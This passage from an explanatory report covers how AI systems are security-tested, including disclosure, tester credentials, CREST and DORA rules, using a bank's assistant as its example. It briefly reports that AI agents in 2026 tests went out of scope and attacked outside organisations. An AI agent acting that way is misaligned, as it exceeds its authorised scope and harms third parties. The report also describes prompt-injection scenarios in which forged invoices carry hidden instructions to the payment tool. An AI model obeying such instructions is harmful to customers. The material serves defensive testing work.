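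Of the five organisations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have the least visible terms. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily, so one that was unhappy with a report could decline the next test. Still, AISI has published unwelcome findings, including its account of the agents that went out of scope in its own tests. It also circulates the Canadian institute's post, which it summarises as an argument for maximum transparency, with evaluators withholding only sensitive details.

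The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that evaluators published in September, comes closest to a common rule. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for companies to encourage them to explain where they disagree with each other or with company staff, but it is not binding. According to Charnock and colleagues, the earlier AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standard yet covered how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

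Good contract terms don't remove all of a company's influence. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, the researchers also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had lost nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting and redaction. Contract terms can't remove that worry, but publishing a list of the changes the company asked for would at least let readers judge how much it affected the report.

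### Whether secrecy makes results worthless

A test that the public can't examine can still be useful, because the people who can act on its results aren't always members of the public. Some critics think such a test is only a form of publicity, and their objection has some force.

#### A full report that only the regulator sees

A test result can be valuable even if only the regulator sees the full report. If an evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, for example, the regulator can demand changes. The EU code relies partly on this kind of reporting. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have to include external evaluations in their reports on each model. They also have to tell regulators about serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, and keep records of their safety work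 for at least ten years.

The arrangement depends on the regulator having the staff to understand the report and the will to act on it. If the regulator does nothing, nobody else knows that action was needed. The bank also learns nothing about the model it has bought. And the evaluator may not be free to approach the regulator, because OpenAI's excerpts allow disclosures "required by law or court order" but don't mention voluntary ones. The contract should expressly allow reports to regulators, so that an evaluator who finds something alarming doesn't have to wait for a subpoena.

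#### A public summary

Readers can learn something useful from a reviewer's conclusion even when they can't see all the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on material that Anthropic had not made public, so readers couldn't check all of the reasoning. They did learn that a qualified outsider had seen more than they had and remained unconvinced. The verdict was credible partly because METR was free to make it unfavourable and explained in an appendix how it had obtained the material.

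Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or disprove these claims and publicly report their findings. This suits confidential work because evaluators can publish a verdict on a specific claim even when much of the evidence has to stay private.

A summary can also contain too little information to be useful. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish at least the purpose of a test, the method, the version and settings of the model, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. With a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere between 74% and 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. A summary that gave only the two scores would mislead people into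 choosing the second model.

The bank can safely publish how many attempts its testers made, how many distinct ideas they tried, and which version of the assistant they tested, because these details would barely help an attacker. The statement "Independent experts have tested our assistant" wouldn't help an attacker either, but customers would learn nothing from it about how safe the assistant is.

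#### A silent fix

In the third case, a developer receives a report of a serious flaw, corrects it and never mentions it. Customers who use the corrected version are safer, so the test was worth doing. Publishing the details before the correction would have put them in danger.

Staying silent about a flaw after correcting it can also harm people. A bank that stays on an older version of the model while it tests the new one still has the flaw and doesn't know that it should hurry. If criminals used the flaw before the correction, the people they robbed have no reason to look for the cause. Other developers may have the same flaw in their own models without knowing it. Nobody outside the company can check whether the correction removed the behaviour or only made it rarer. With the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, outsiders at least knew that there was a fix to ask about.

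It therefore seems right to keep a flaw secret until there is a fix, and then to send customers a notice listing the affected versions and what they should do. The notice can leave out the prompts if they would still work elsewhere.

### Who has to hear about a flaw

Whoever can fix a flaw should normally be told about it first. At the bank, the testers report everything to the bank, which passes on flaws in the model, the cloud service and the open-source packages to their owners. The bank should also receive information from the model company. ETSI's standard recommends that the company share its test results with the bank, and requires that the bank and its customers be warned about unresolved threats. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions probably counts as such a threat, so the bank would have to warn customers that a letter they upload could influence the assistant's answers.

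A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out where outsiders can report a flaw and what will happen next. Under its policy for cataloguing vulnerabilities, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It keeps the report confidential and asks the finder not to share the details while it works on a fix. Researchers often agree to stay silent for about 90 days. A finder would benefit from agreeing on an end date at the start, because fixing a weakness that comes from training could take years.

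OpenAI also finds flaws in other companies' software, which it handles under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. The policy sets no strict timetable for publishing them. OpenAI may publish a flaw with the owner's permission or if there is credible evidence that attackers are already using it. In some circumstances it may also inform the public, or official bodies such as CISA, the US cyber-security agency, without the owner's consent. This is sensible, since an owner who ignores a warning shouldn't be able to keep the flaw secret. Outsiders who report flaws to OpenAI could reasonably ask for the same freedom.

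Both policies work best when only one company has to fix the flaw. Flaws in language models often affect several companies, because developers train their models in similar ways, and a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may get past others'. A researcher who reports such a prompt to only one company leaves the rest exposed. Finding the right contact at each company and agreeing on a publication date with all of them can take longer than finding the flaw.

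Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, so that companies could reproduce them and judge how serious they were. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not only conventional security bugs, and protect people who reported them in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers.

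The main difficulty is that every additional recipient can leak the report. If a coordinator informs 20 companies and each has a 98% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them do is about 67% (0.98²⁰). A software company can end the danger with a patch, but several model developers may still be trying to fix the flaw when it becomes public. The coordinator could start with a general description and send the working prompts only to companies whose models turn out to be vulnerable. It would also have to decide when to tell businesses such as the bank, which can't retrain the model but can put a confirmation screen in front of the payment tool the same day.

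## How testers and testing firms are qualified

If a firm finds nothing wrong with the bank's assistant, the assistant may be secure or the testers may not have been skilled enough to find its flaws. The bank needs some reason to think that a better firm wouldn't have found anything either. A contract can settle who pays the testers, what they may see and what they may publish, but it can't make them skilled, so the bank has to look for evidence of skill before it signs.

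### The skills a test needs

| Target | What testers must be able to do | A typical mistake without this skill |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, networks, the app and the payment tool | Find ordinary software flaws, combine them, and stop before causing damage | Reporting each flaw as minor when two of them together expose customers' letters |
| The model, its filters and the document search | Work out how these parts process text, and which of them caused a failure | Blaming the model for a fault in the search, so that the bank fixes the wrong part |
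| Any rate or comparison | Choose the number of attempts, keep them independent, check the scoring and state the uncertainty | Reporting "no successful attacks" after 50 versions of one prompt |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons | Judge whether an answer would work in practice and how much it would help someone | Counting a fluent but useless recipe as dangerous, or overlooking a short hint that solves the hardest step |

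The bank's forged-invoice test draws on most of these skills. A security tester uploads the invoice by the ordinary route and checks which requests the payment tool accepts. Someone who understands retrieval works out why the search finds the invoice for one question but not another. Someone with statistical training decides how many wordings to try and how to count a partial success, such as a payment request for the wrong amount. A fraud investigator can tell whether a real customer would ever upload such an invoice.

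Few people can do all of this. AI and cyber red teams have worked mostly separately, so most testers have probably trained in only one field. For a two-week test, the bank might need a security tester throughout, a machine-learning engineer for one week, and a statistician and a fraud investigator for two days each.

The statistician should join the team before testing starts. Suppose the testers make 200 attempts on Monday with the bank's filter off and 200 on Friday with it on, but the supplier changes the model on Wednesday. No later analysis can separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the new model. The testers could have avoided this problem with almost no extra work by alternating between the two settings.

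Tests of dangerous capabilities need even more care, because evaluators often want to know whether a model helps people do something they couldn't do otherwise. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and evaluators are testing whether a model raises this to 20%. They need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A biologist who had never designed a trial might recruit 20, find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

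Testers also need to be able to check what their AI tools produce. In a survey of 26 testing providers by CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits security firms, 92% rated checking AI-generated technical output as an essential skill for the coming year (Help Net Security, *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, 2026).

### What a tester can show

The best-known certificates in penetration testing come from practical exams. Candidates for the OSCP, offered by the training company OffSec, have almost 24 hours to break into machines on a test network and then another day to write a report. In Britain, CREST and The Cyber Scheme examine testers. These certificates are good evidence that someone can attack ordinary systems, which make up much of the bank's assistant, but they were designed before most companies used language models.

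OffSec (2026) also offers a course in AI red teaming that leads to the OffSec AI Red Teamer certificate, or OSAI. It covers attacks on AI agents, on the software that coordinates several agents, on retrieval systems and embedding models, and on the supply chain of language models. The exam is a 24-hour practical red-team exercise. OffSec intends the course for experienced penetration testers, red teamers and security engineers.

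This list matches the layers of the bank's assistant well, and a practical exam is surely better evidence than a multiple-choice one. But the description comes from the company that sells the certificate, and its announcement gives no pass rate and doesn't mention experiment design or measuring how often an attack succeeds. Such an exam mainly rewards breaking in. The bank also wants to know how hard the testers tried where they failed, and a person could pass without being able to answer that well.

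Some other kinds of tester have a formal standard of competence. For example, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 19896-2:2026* (2026) sets minimum knowledge and skills for people who test cryptographic modules under the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. These testers check a product against a fixed list of requirements, so it is fairly clear what they have to know. People who test AI systems by attacking them have no such list, and no competence standard as precise seems to exist for them yet.

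Degrees and publications are better evidence of skills that security exams don't test. A doctorate in microbiology suggests someone can recognise a workable protocol, and a published evaluation lets the client see how its author chose samples and handled uncertainty. A paper with 30 authors shows less about any one of them, so the client should ask what the candidate contributed.

Past findings are the evidence closest to the work itself. A tester might point to software flaws with public reference numbers, paid bounty reports, or a jailbreak that a developer has acknowledged. But confidentiality agreements keep much of the best work secret, and one impressive find may owe a lot to luck. The bank could ask each candidate to describe a past test in general terms, including what they looked for and didn't find. Someone who can explain a negative result clearly has probably thought about the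 limits of their methods.

### The EU code on evaluation teams

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires teams that evaluate models for systemic risk to combine technical expertise with relevant knowledge of the risk. The Code doesn't rely on any one certificate. A team can meet the requirement even if no member could meet it alone, which fits the four rows of skills above.

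During the drafting, industry objected to detailed credentials for evaluators, and there is a good case for the objection. The field is only a few years old, and many of the people who are best at breaking models taught themselves. A rule requiring a doctorate would exclude them, while also admitting people with a doctorate in a barely related subject.

However, general wording lets the developer decide whether its own team is good enough. A developer could assign two software engineers to a biological test, have them read some papers, and claim that the team now has the relevant knowledge. A regulator would find it harder to dispute that claim than to show that a required qualification was missing. A reasonable compromise is to let developers choose their evidence of expertise but require them to publish it, with a short statement of who on the team covered each skill. Readers could then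 see, for example, whether anyone on the team had worked in a laboratory.

### What a firm can show

A certificate belongs to an individual tester, and the person the bank met at the sales meeting may not do the test. Schemes for firms deal with this partly by examining how the firm recruits and supervises testers and reports its findings. The contract should still name the testers and require the bank's agreement before the firm replaces one.

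In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies under its CHECK scheme, mainly to test the systems of government bodies and other essential services. CHECK companies must use staff with approved qualifications and suitable experience, follow recognised methods and report to a set standard. The scheme developed around conventional systems, so CHECK status is good evidence that a firm could test the bank's servers but weak evidence that it could test the model.

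In November 2026 the NCSC added a scheme called Cyber Adversary Simulation, which assesses suppliers of red teaming for organisations against a standard the centre wrote. The suppliers study a customer's technology and the threats it faces, then plan attacks for that customer and try to achieve agreed objectives. They aren't limited to the documented methods of known attackers. The centre is starting with a basic version to test demand and refine the method.

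CREST accredits testing firms in many countries. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that more than 100 organisations, over 10% of its worldwide membership, were founding signatories of CREST's charter on the responsible use of AI. Signing the charter is only a promise, whereas accreditation involves an assessment, and CREST can act on complaints against the firms it accredits. In 2026 CREST introduced two kinds of AI accreditation with very similar names.

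#### Testing done with AI

On 28 July 2026, CREST opened applications for its first AI accreditation. In CREST's announcement, Simpson (2026) describes two additions to its standards. Domain 7 covers how a firm governs and oversees its use of AI and tells clients about it. Annex B covers the use of AI in penetration tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, the accreditation is optional, and a firm that holds it is subject to CREST's complaints and disciplinary procedures.

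The first ten firms received the accreditation in early September. Infosecurity Magazine's list of them includes ImmuniWeb, Packetlabs and Closed Door Security. Ten accreditations within about six weeks is quick, but CREST builds the module on its existing penetration testing accreditation, and the firms may have prepared in advance.

This module, "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing", covers testing done with AI, so it doesn't show that a firm can test an AI system. A firm could qualify by using a language model responsibly to test office networks, without ever having attacked a language model. The module still matters to the bank, which wants to know what happens to its source code and customers' letters when the testers use AI. But a buyer who looks for "AI" and "penetration testing" in the name could easily choose the wrong accreditation.

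#### Testing of AI systems

CREST launched an accreditation for testing AI systems, "Security Testing of AI", on 25 August 2026. As Tarre explains, the assessment covers a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, tools, governance and quality controls, how it identifies risks specific to AI, and the evidence for its conclusions. The testing must cover the whole system, including the prompts, document search, memory, tools and the software that connects them, as well as any other systems that the model's replies affect. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* adds that firms that aren't CREST members can also apply. Every applicant must hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

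For the bank, this is the more useful of CREST's two AI accreditations. Its evidence requirement could also improve reports, if assessors reject a claim such as "the model is resistant to attack" when the firm can't say how many attempts it made. It is less clear how demanding the assessment is, because the published descriptions don't mention a practical trial in which the firm has to attack a test system.

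No firm appears to have announced by early December 2026 that it holds the accreditation. One CREST member, Sentrium Security, said at the launch that it intended to apply. So the bank can't yet limit its search to accredited firms, but it can ask every bidder for the evidence that CREST's assessors would want to see.

#### Other labels

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private firm. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced in November that it had become fully accredited to audit against the standard. It first received provisional accreditation, then audited an AI company, Cresta, while AIUC observed. Observing an audit should reveal more about a firm's ability than reading its policies. But AIUC carries out the technical evaluations itself, including thousands of adversarial prompts, while the auditor reviews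 the code, configuration and logs. The accreditation therefore shows little about whether Sensiba's own staff could attack an agent successfully.

Two services from the British Standards Institution (BSI) could also be mistaken for evidence of a tester's skill. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a performance assessment for applications such as chatbots, which can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and free of abuse. It assesses the product, not the people who test it, and a chatbot could do very well on those measures and still act on a forged invoice. BSI is also accredited to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation (BSI, 2025). This certificate shows that a testing firm has procedures for managing AI, not that its testers can find flaws.

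### What new laws require of auditors

Two American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. An auditor checks whether an organisation meets a set of requirements, which may not involve attacking any system. Governments are now deciding who is competent to audit, and they may later apply the same ideas to security testers.

CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed two bills together in September. SB 813 covers how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the Legislature's summary). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

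| | California, AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" | Large developers of the most capable models, and the auditors they hire |
| From when | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later |
| Competence | Auditors register, pay a fee and supply specified information; the summary mentions no exam or minimum experience | "Demonstrated competence", including experience in employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of these models |
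| Independence | No interest or relationship likely to impair the auditor's judgement, and no job talks with the audited company during the audit | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result |
| Report | Includes a signed, dated statement that the audit followed the law | Covers compliance, internal controls, methods, conflicts of interest and the names of the staff, with the lead auditor's signature |

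California's register will make auditors easier to find and hold to account. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and the public can report misconduct. The responsible agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. This gives auditors a reason to behave well, but registration is not evidence of skill. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, presumably because their state board already supervises them. That board's expertise is in accounting, so it would have to learn about AI before it could judge a complaint that an auditor had misunderstood a model.

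A penetration test of an AI system may need a registered auditor, depending on whether it meets the law's definition of a covered audit. A testing firm with clients in California should find out before 2029 whether its tests meet that definition.

Illinois is more specific about competence, but its rule concerns the firm's experience with experts. An accounting firm with no safety researchers on staff could qualify if it had contracted some in the past. That may be sensible, since a compliance audit requires knowledge of both auditing and AI safety. It becomes a problem if the expert reviews only a small part of the work and the accountants judge the rest. The staff list in the audit report lets the regulator see who took part, but it may not show how much each person did.

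The audit section of the Illinois act does not specify an exam for auditors or an agency to approve them beforehand. The developer chooses the auditor, so any dispute about the auditor's competence is likely to start only after the report appears. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue above $500 million could afford these penalties and would probably worry more about the publicity.

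In an Illinois audit, the auditor determines whether a developer has published and followed its plan for managing catastrophic risks, including its practices for protecting unreleased weights. This isn't a security test, because the auditor might confirm that the developer followed every step without anyone trying to steal the weights. The bank's supplier may eventually have such an audit, and the bank should read the published summary, but the summary can't replace test results. The bank's own legal requirements for testers come from DORA.

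### Whether credentials predict results

No published study seems to have compared testers with and without a credential on the same AI system. Buyers who pay more for certified testers or accredited firms are therefore assuming that they will find more flaws, or at least miss fewer serious ones. The schemes are too new to have much of a record, and CREST's accreditation for testing AI is only a few months old.

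There is still some reason to expect qualifications to be related to ability. A person who can break into a practice system within 24 hours can probably break into some real ones, and a firm that has to document its methods is less likely to leave out large parts of the scope. An exam's value depends on how often capable testers pass it and how often others do. Suppose half of the applicants could find the serious flaws in the bank's assistant, and that 90% of these pass, along with 40% of the rest. The chance that a randomly chosen certificate holder is capable is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%. That is better than the 50% among all applicants, but nearly a third of the certified testers would still miss something serious. Nobody has published either pass rate for OSAI.

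A certificate might also predict good work without having caused it, because strong testers may be more likely to take a hard exam, even if the course taught them little. The difference matters to an employer deciding whether to pay for the course. The bank can use the certificate either way, because it only wants to pick a good tester.

Credentials probably predict some parts of the work better than others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the contractor Irregular all ran tests in which AI agents attacked outsiders. These organisations employ some of the most experienced people in the field, and any sensible scheme would surely have rated them technically competent. The failures were in ordinary matters, such as checking the internet connection, writing clear instructions and reacting to an alert. An exam that measures only the ability to attack would not have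 detected these weaknesses. The incidents suggest that buyers should examine how a firm controls its tests as carefully as they examine its technical skill. They don't show that credentials are useless, since nobody knows how many similar incidents good procedures prevented.

### Measuring testers directly

The bank doesn't have to wait for a study. It can measure how well its own testers work, although each method has a cost.

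#### Planted flaws

The bank can build a copy of the assistant, put known flaws in it and count how many the testers find. It might remove one access check from the document store, let the payment tool accept a confirmation twice, turn off one log, and add a prompt rule that can be overridden with a particular phrase. The flaws should cover every layer, or the exercise will measure only one skill. An employee who isn't involved in the test keeps the list of flaws, and the flaws never go into the live system.

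Ten planted flaws are too few to measure a firm's detection rate precisely. If a firm finds seven, the best estimate of its rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, and another firm that finds five may be just as good. With 40 flaws and 28 found, the interval narrows to about 53% to 83%. Planting 40 realistic flaws takes a lot of work, so it makes most sense for a large bank, or for an accreditation body that could use the same test system for many firms and replace the flaws regularly.

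Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because people can only plant the kinds of mistake they have thought of, and the testers may have thought of them too. A score of 90% on planted flaws therefore doesn't mean the firm finds 90% of real ones. A low score is more useful, since a firm that misses most of the obvious planted flaws shouldn't be testing a payment system. The bank should also count false alarms, because a team that reported every component as vulnerable would otherwise get a perfect score.

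#### A second team

The bank can give two firms the same scope and the same frozen version of the assistant, without letting either see the other's results. When the bank compared its own staff with a firm, it used the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws remained. Comparing two firms also helps it decide which to hire again. If the second firm finds three serious flaws that the first missed, and the first finds none that the second missed, the bank has some reason to prefer the second.

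A full second test doubles the cost, so the bank could limit it to the payment tool, where a missed flaw would do the most damage. Hiring a different firm each year and comparing the reports is not a good substitute, because the assistant will have changed between tests.

Repeating a measurement takes less work than repeating a search. The second team can rerun the first team's prompts and compare the success rates. Suppose the first team reports 12 successes in 300 attempts and the second reports 3 in 300. If both teams were measuring the same rate, a gap that large would appear only about once in 30 such comparisons. The teams may have used different model versions, or they may disagree about what counts as a success. The bank shouldn't rely on the first team's 4% rate until someone has found out why the results differ.

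#### Published records

A firm that publishes some of its work lets buyers judge its reasoning. METR's public reports and reviews, for example, show how the evaluators dealt with evidence they found unconvincing. A commercial firm has less freedom to publish, but it could release anonymised figures for each test: the number of days and attempts, the parts in scope, the findings by severity, and whether the client's fixes passed a retest.

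The number of findings is a poor measure of a testing firm's skill, because it also depends on how badly built the tested systems are and whether the firm reports one flaw as several findings. A record of what testers missed would be more informative. If an attacker later uses a flaw that was in scope, the firm and the client should record it. Firms have little reason to volunteer such cases, but an accreditation body could require confidential reports and publish the totals. CREST would be well placed to collect this information because it already handles complaints.

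### Automated tools as testers

Testing firms increasingly use automated tools for part of the work, from scanners and sets of attack prompts to AI agents that plan their own attacks. Degrees don't apply to these tools, and CREST's July module assesses the firms that use them. A tool, like a person, should be judged on evidence that it finds the flaws that matter.

A tool is easier to assess than a human tester in one respect, because the bank can run it 50 times on the same copy of the assistant, with the same planted flaws, and reset the copy after each run. A human tester would remember the answers after the first attempt. Repeated runs also show how consistent the tool is. An agent that finds a flaw in 10 of 50 runs misses it 80% of the time, so one clean run is little evidence that the flaw is absent. If the runs are independent, the agent has a 67% chance of finding the flaw at least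 once in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵).

Tools for testing language models add another source of error, because they usually rely on software to decide whether each attack worked. Suppose an attack succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, and the scoring software catches every success but also marks 1% of the harmless replies as successes. In a large test, the tool would report a success rate of about 1.5%, three times the true figure, and most of the reported successes would be false alarms. A person should therefore read all the reported successes, or a random sample if there are too many, together with a sample of the reported failures.

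Autonomous agents can go further than a fixed set of prompts because they can react to what they find, but they may also attack things they shouldn't. The agents that attacked outside organisations during tests in 2026 were often very good at finding flaws, and would have scored well in a trial that measured only that. A trial of such a tool therefore has to take place in a closed environment and include tempting targets outside the permitted scope, to see whether the tool attacks them. One attack on a forbidden target should outweigh several extra findings.

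Most testing firms seem to share this caution. Help Net Security reports that 81% of the providers in CREST's survey had gone beyond experimenting with AI in threat-led penetration tests. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out testing on its own, and only one commercial provider did. Scope and operational control were among the top three risks for 68%, and 62% thought that autonomous actions needed the client's explicit approval. These are the opinions of a small group of firms about their own work, so they are evidence of current practice but not of whether human control improves the results. Waiting for a person's approval can also make a simulated attack slower than a real one.

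Automated tools are a good way for the bank to repeat known attacks after every change, while people search for unknown flaws. The balance may shift as the tools improve, and the bank can track this by testing them on flaws it has planted. It should repeat this test whenever the vendor changes the model behind a tool, because the earlier score was for a different model.

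## Threat-led penetration testing in European finance, applied to an AI assistant

The bank has had to negotiate the terms of most of its tests, from the scope to the supplier's help. If the bank is large enough, EU law sets many of these terms for one kind of test, the threat-led penetration test. Testers work on live systems and imitate the attackers who, according to research on real threats, are most likely to target the organisation. Despite its name, the test is red teaming of an organisation, and most of the staff don't know about it.

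The basic duties are in Articles 24 to 27 of DORA. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds detailed rules that are equally binding. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a handbook for running threat-led penetration tests. Authorities can choose whether to adopt it, and DORA's rules take precedence where the two differ.

### Which banks have to do it

DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers must be independent but may be the firm's own staff. DORA lists scans, source-code reviews and penetration tests among the possible methods. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, explains that no firm has to use them all.

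Firms that an authority selects must also run threat-led tests, normally every three years. Authorities must select systemically important banks unless a bank's risks don't justify the test. The same applies to payment institutions with more than €150 billion of payments in each of the two previous years. Authorities can also select other firms because of their size, their links to the rest of the financial system or their IT risks. Most small banks will probably never have to run a test, which seems reasonable because the FMA describes the tests as very resource-intensive.

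If the bank in the example is systemically important and the ECB supervises it directly, the ECB appoints a test manager and at least one alternate, who check that the bank follows the rules. The bank runs the test through a small control team of its own staff.

### Agreeing the scope

The bank has three months from the ECB's notification of the test to submit a project plan and a code name, and six months to submit a scope document that its board has approved. In the scope document, the bank lists every critical or important function and explains why it will leave any of them out of the test. For each function in scope, the bank names the supporting systems, says which it outsources, and proposes flags, the objectives the testers will try to reach.

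Broadly, DORA treats a function as critical or important if its disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or services, or if its failure would materially impair the firm's legal compliance. Making payments clearly qualifies at a large retail bank. The bank should list the assistant among the systems that support payments. Customers can still pay through the ordinary app when the assistant is down, but a working assistant that acts on forged invoices could start thousands of wrong payments.

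Leaving the payment tool out of scope would restrict the testers, who may not include out-of-scope systems without authorisation. If they discovered halfway through the test that the assistant offered a route to the tool, the head of the control team and the test managers would have to approve a change of plan before the testers could use that route.

### Choosing the attackers

An outside threat intelligence provider then studies the bank, typically for about four weeks. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, web addresses that resemble the bank's, and details useful to an attacker that employees have posted online. It also profiles likely attackers and proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three of them. The provider's report must include scenarios that threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information.

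For the bank, the three scenarios might be:

- Fraudsters send customers invoices with hidden instructions. The flag is a €1 payment that a test customer never confirmed.
- Criminals buy an employee's password and enter the document store. The flag is a marked letter in a test customer's file.
- An extortion gang takes over the servers that run the orchestration software. The flag is the ability to shut them down, which the testers prove by leaving a harmless file there.

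No more than one of the selected scenarios may rest on an imagined future threat. This rule keeps tests realistic, but it makes new kinds of AI attack harder to include. If the provider finds no known group that has attacked a bank's assistant with hidden instructions, the invoice scenario may have to count as the one imagined threat. The bank could argue that invoice fraud is an old threat and the hidden text is only a new technique. The ECB would probably accept this, but a more unusual attack on the model might have to wait for the next test.

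### The attack

The testers write a plan that sets out the attack paths and the permitted and forbidden techniques. The control team and the authority must approve it. The attack then lasts at least 12 weeks, far longer than most penetration tests, and the testers report every week. The control team can suspend the test if it threatens data or an important service.

Testers who get stuck may receive help or information from the control team, called a leg-up. For example, it might give them an ordinary employee's login after they have spent several weeks failing to steal one. At the bank, it could also give them a hidden instruction that had already worked on a copy of the assistant. This would help because a covert team can't send hundreds of experimental prompts without attracting attention, and the live test is mainly meant to check whether the staff notice what happens next.

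### Closure and attestation

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers submit their report within four weeks. Within ten weeks, the defenders must report what they detected at each step, include the matching log entries, and replay the attack with the testers. The control team also runs a purple-teaming exercise, in which the two sides examine weaknesses and try things the testers could not do earlier. Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing each finding.

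A bank that took until every deadline would need about 60 weeks: 26 for preparation, four for threat intelligence, 12 for the attack, ten for the reports and eight for the remediation plan. This excludes time for planning the attack and getting the authority's approvals. The model company might replace its model two or three times in that period, so the testers' report should record which version they attacked and when.

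After the test, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test followed the rules. It lists the dates, the functions in scope, the suppliers that took part and the length of the attack, but not how well the bank defended itself. The ECB's framework rules out a "pass or fail". A bank could therefore receive an attestation even if the testers reached every flag. It would mislead customers if it advertised the attestation as proof that its assistant was safe.

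### Who may carry out the test

Under DORA, testers must be of the highest suitability and reputation and have specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They must also provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the tests. The European Commission's rules add the requirements in the table.

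| | External red team | Threat intelligence provider | In-house red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A manager with at least 5 years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two testers with 2 years each | A manager with at least 5 years' experience in threat intelligence, and at least one colleague with 2 years | A test lead and at least two others, all employed by the bank or its group's IT company for the past 12 months |
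| References | At least five | At least three | No fixed number |
| Past assignments, counted across the team | At least five | At least three | No fixed number |
| Insurance | Covers misconduct and negligence | Covers misconduct and negligence | Covers misconduct and negligence |

External firms must also provide detailed CVs and copies of suitable certificates, so a firm that relied only on a code of conduct would probably struggle to qualify. A company that supplies both the red team and the threat intelligence must keep the two groups of staff separate.

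Some banks may use their own red team if the authority approves and finds that the bank has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. They must still hire an external threat intelligence provider, and must use external testers for at least every third test. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. The bank in the example doesn't have this choice, because DORA requires banks that the ECB supervises directly to use only external testers.

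The expected skills include exploit development, social engineering, physical break-ins and knowledge of the client's business, but neither DORA nor the Commission's regulation lists machine learning or statistics among them. A team that had tested five banks but never a language model could meet every numerical requirement, while excellent AI researchers without the references would normally not qualify. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet all the Commission's criteria if it records how it will reduce the resulting risks. It would be simpler to hire a qualifying red team and ask it to add a machine-learning engineer, which the rules allow because they set only a minimum team size.

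Two CREST schemes could help the bank find such a firm: an accreditation for testing AI systems, and extra requirements for using AI in threat-led tests. In July 2026, CREST's website listed both as coming soon. The accreditation opened in August, but no firm appears to have announced that it is accredited.

### Who may know about it

Only the control team, the board, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may know about a planned or current test, and only as far as they need to. The control team must consult the test managers before telling any of the defenders. People who work on the test refer to it by its code name where possible.

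If an employee notices the attack, the defence is working and the test can continue. The control team proposes a way to keep the test secret, perhaps by telling only that employee, and the test managers decide whether to accept it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) suggests that the control team include people near the top of the bank's incident-reporting chain, who can stop an alert from reaching the police or another authority by mistake.

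A leak before the attack is more serious, because defenders who expect a test will watch more closely. If the control team suspects a leak, it must tell the test manager immediately. The ECB may then refuse the attestation, although the bank can still finish the test for its own benefit. The bank therefore has a strong reason to keep the control team small.

### Suppliers and pooled tests

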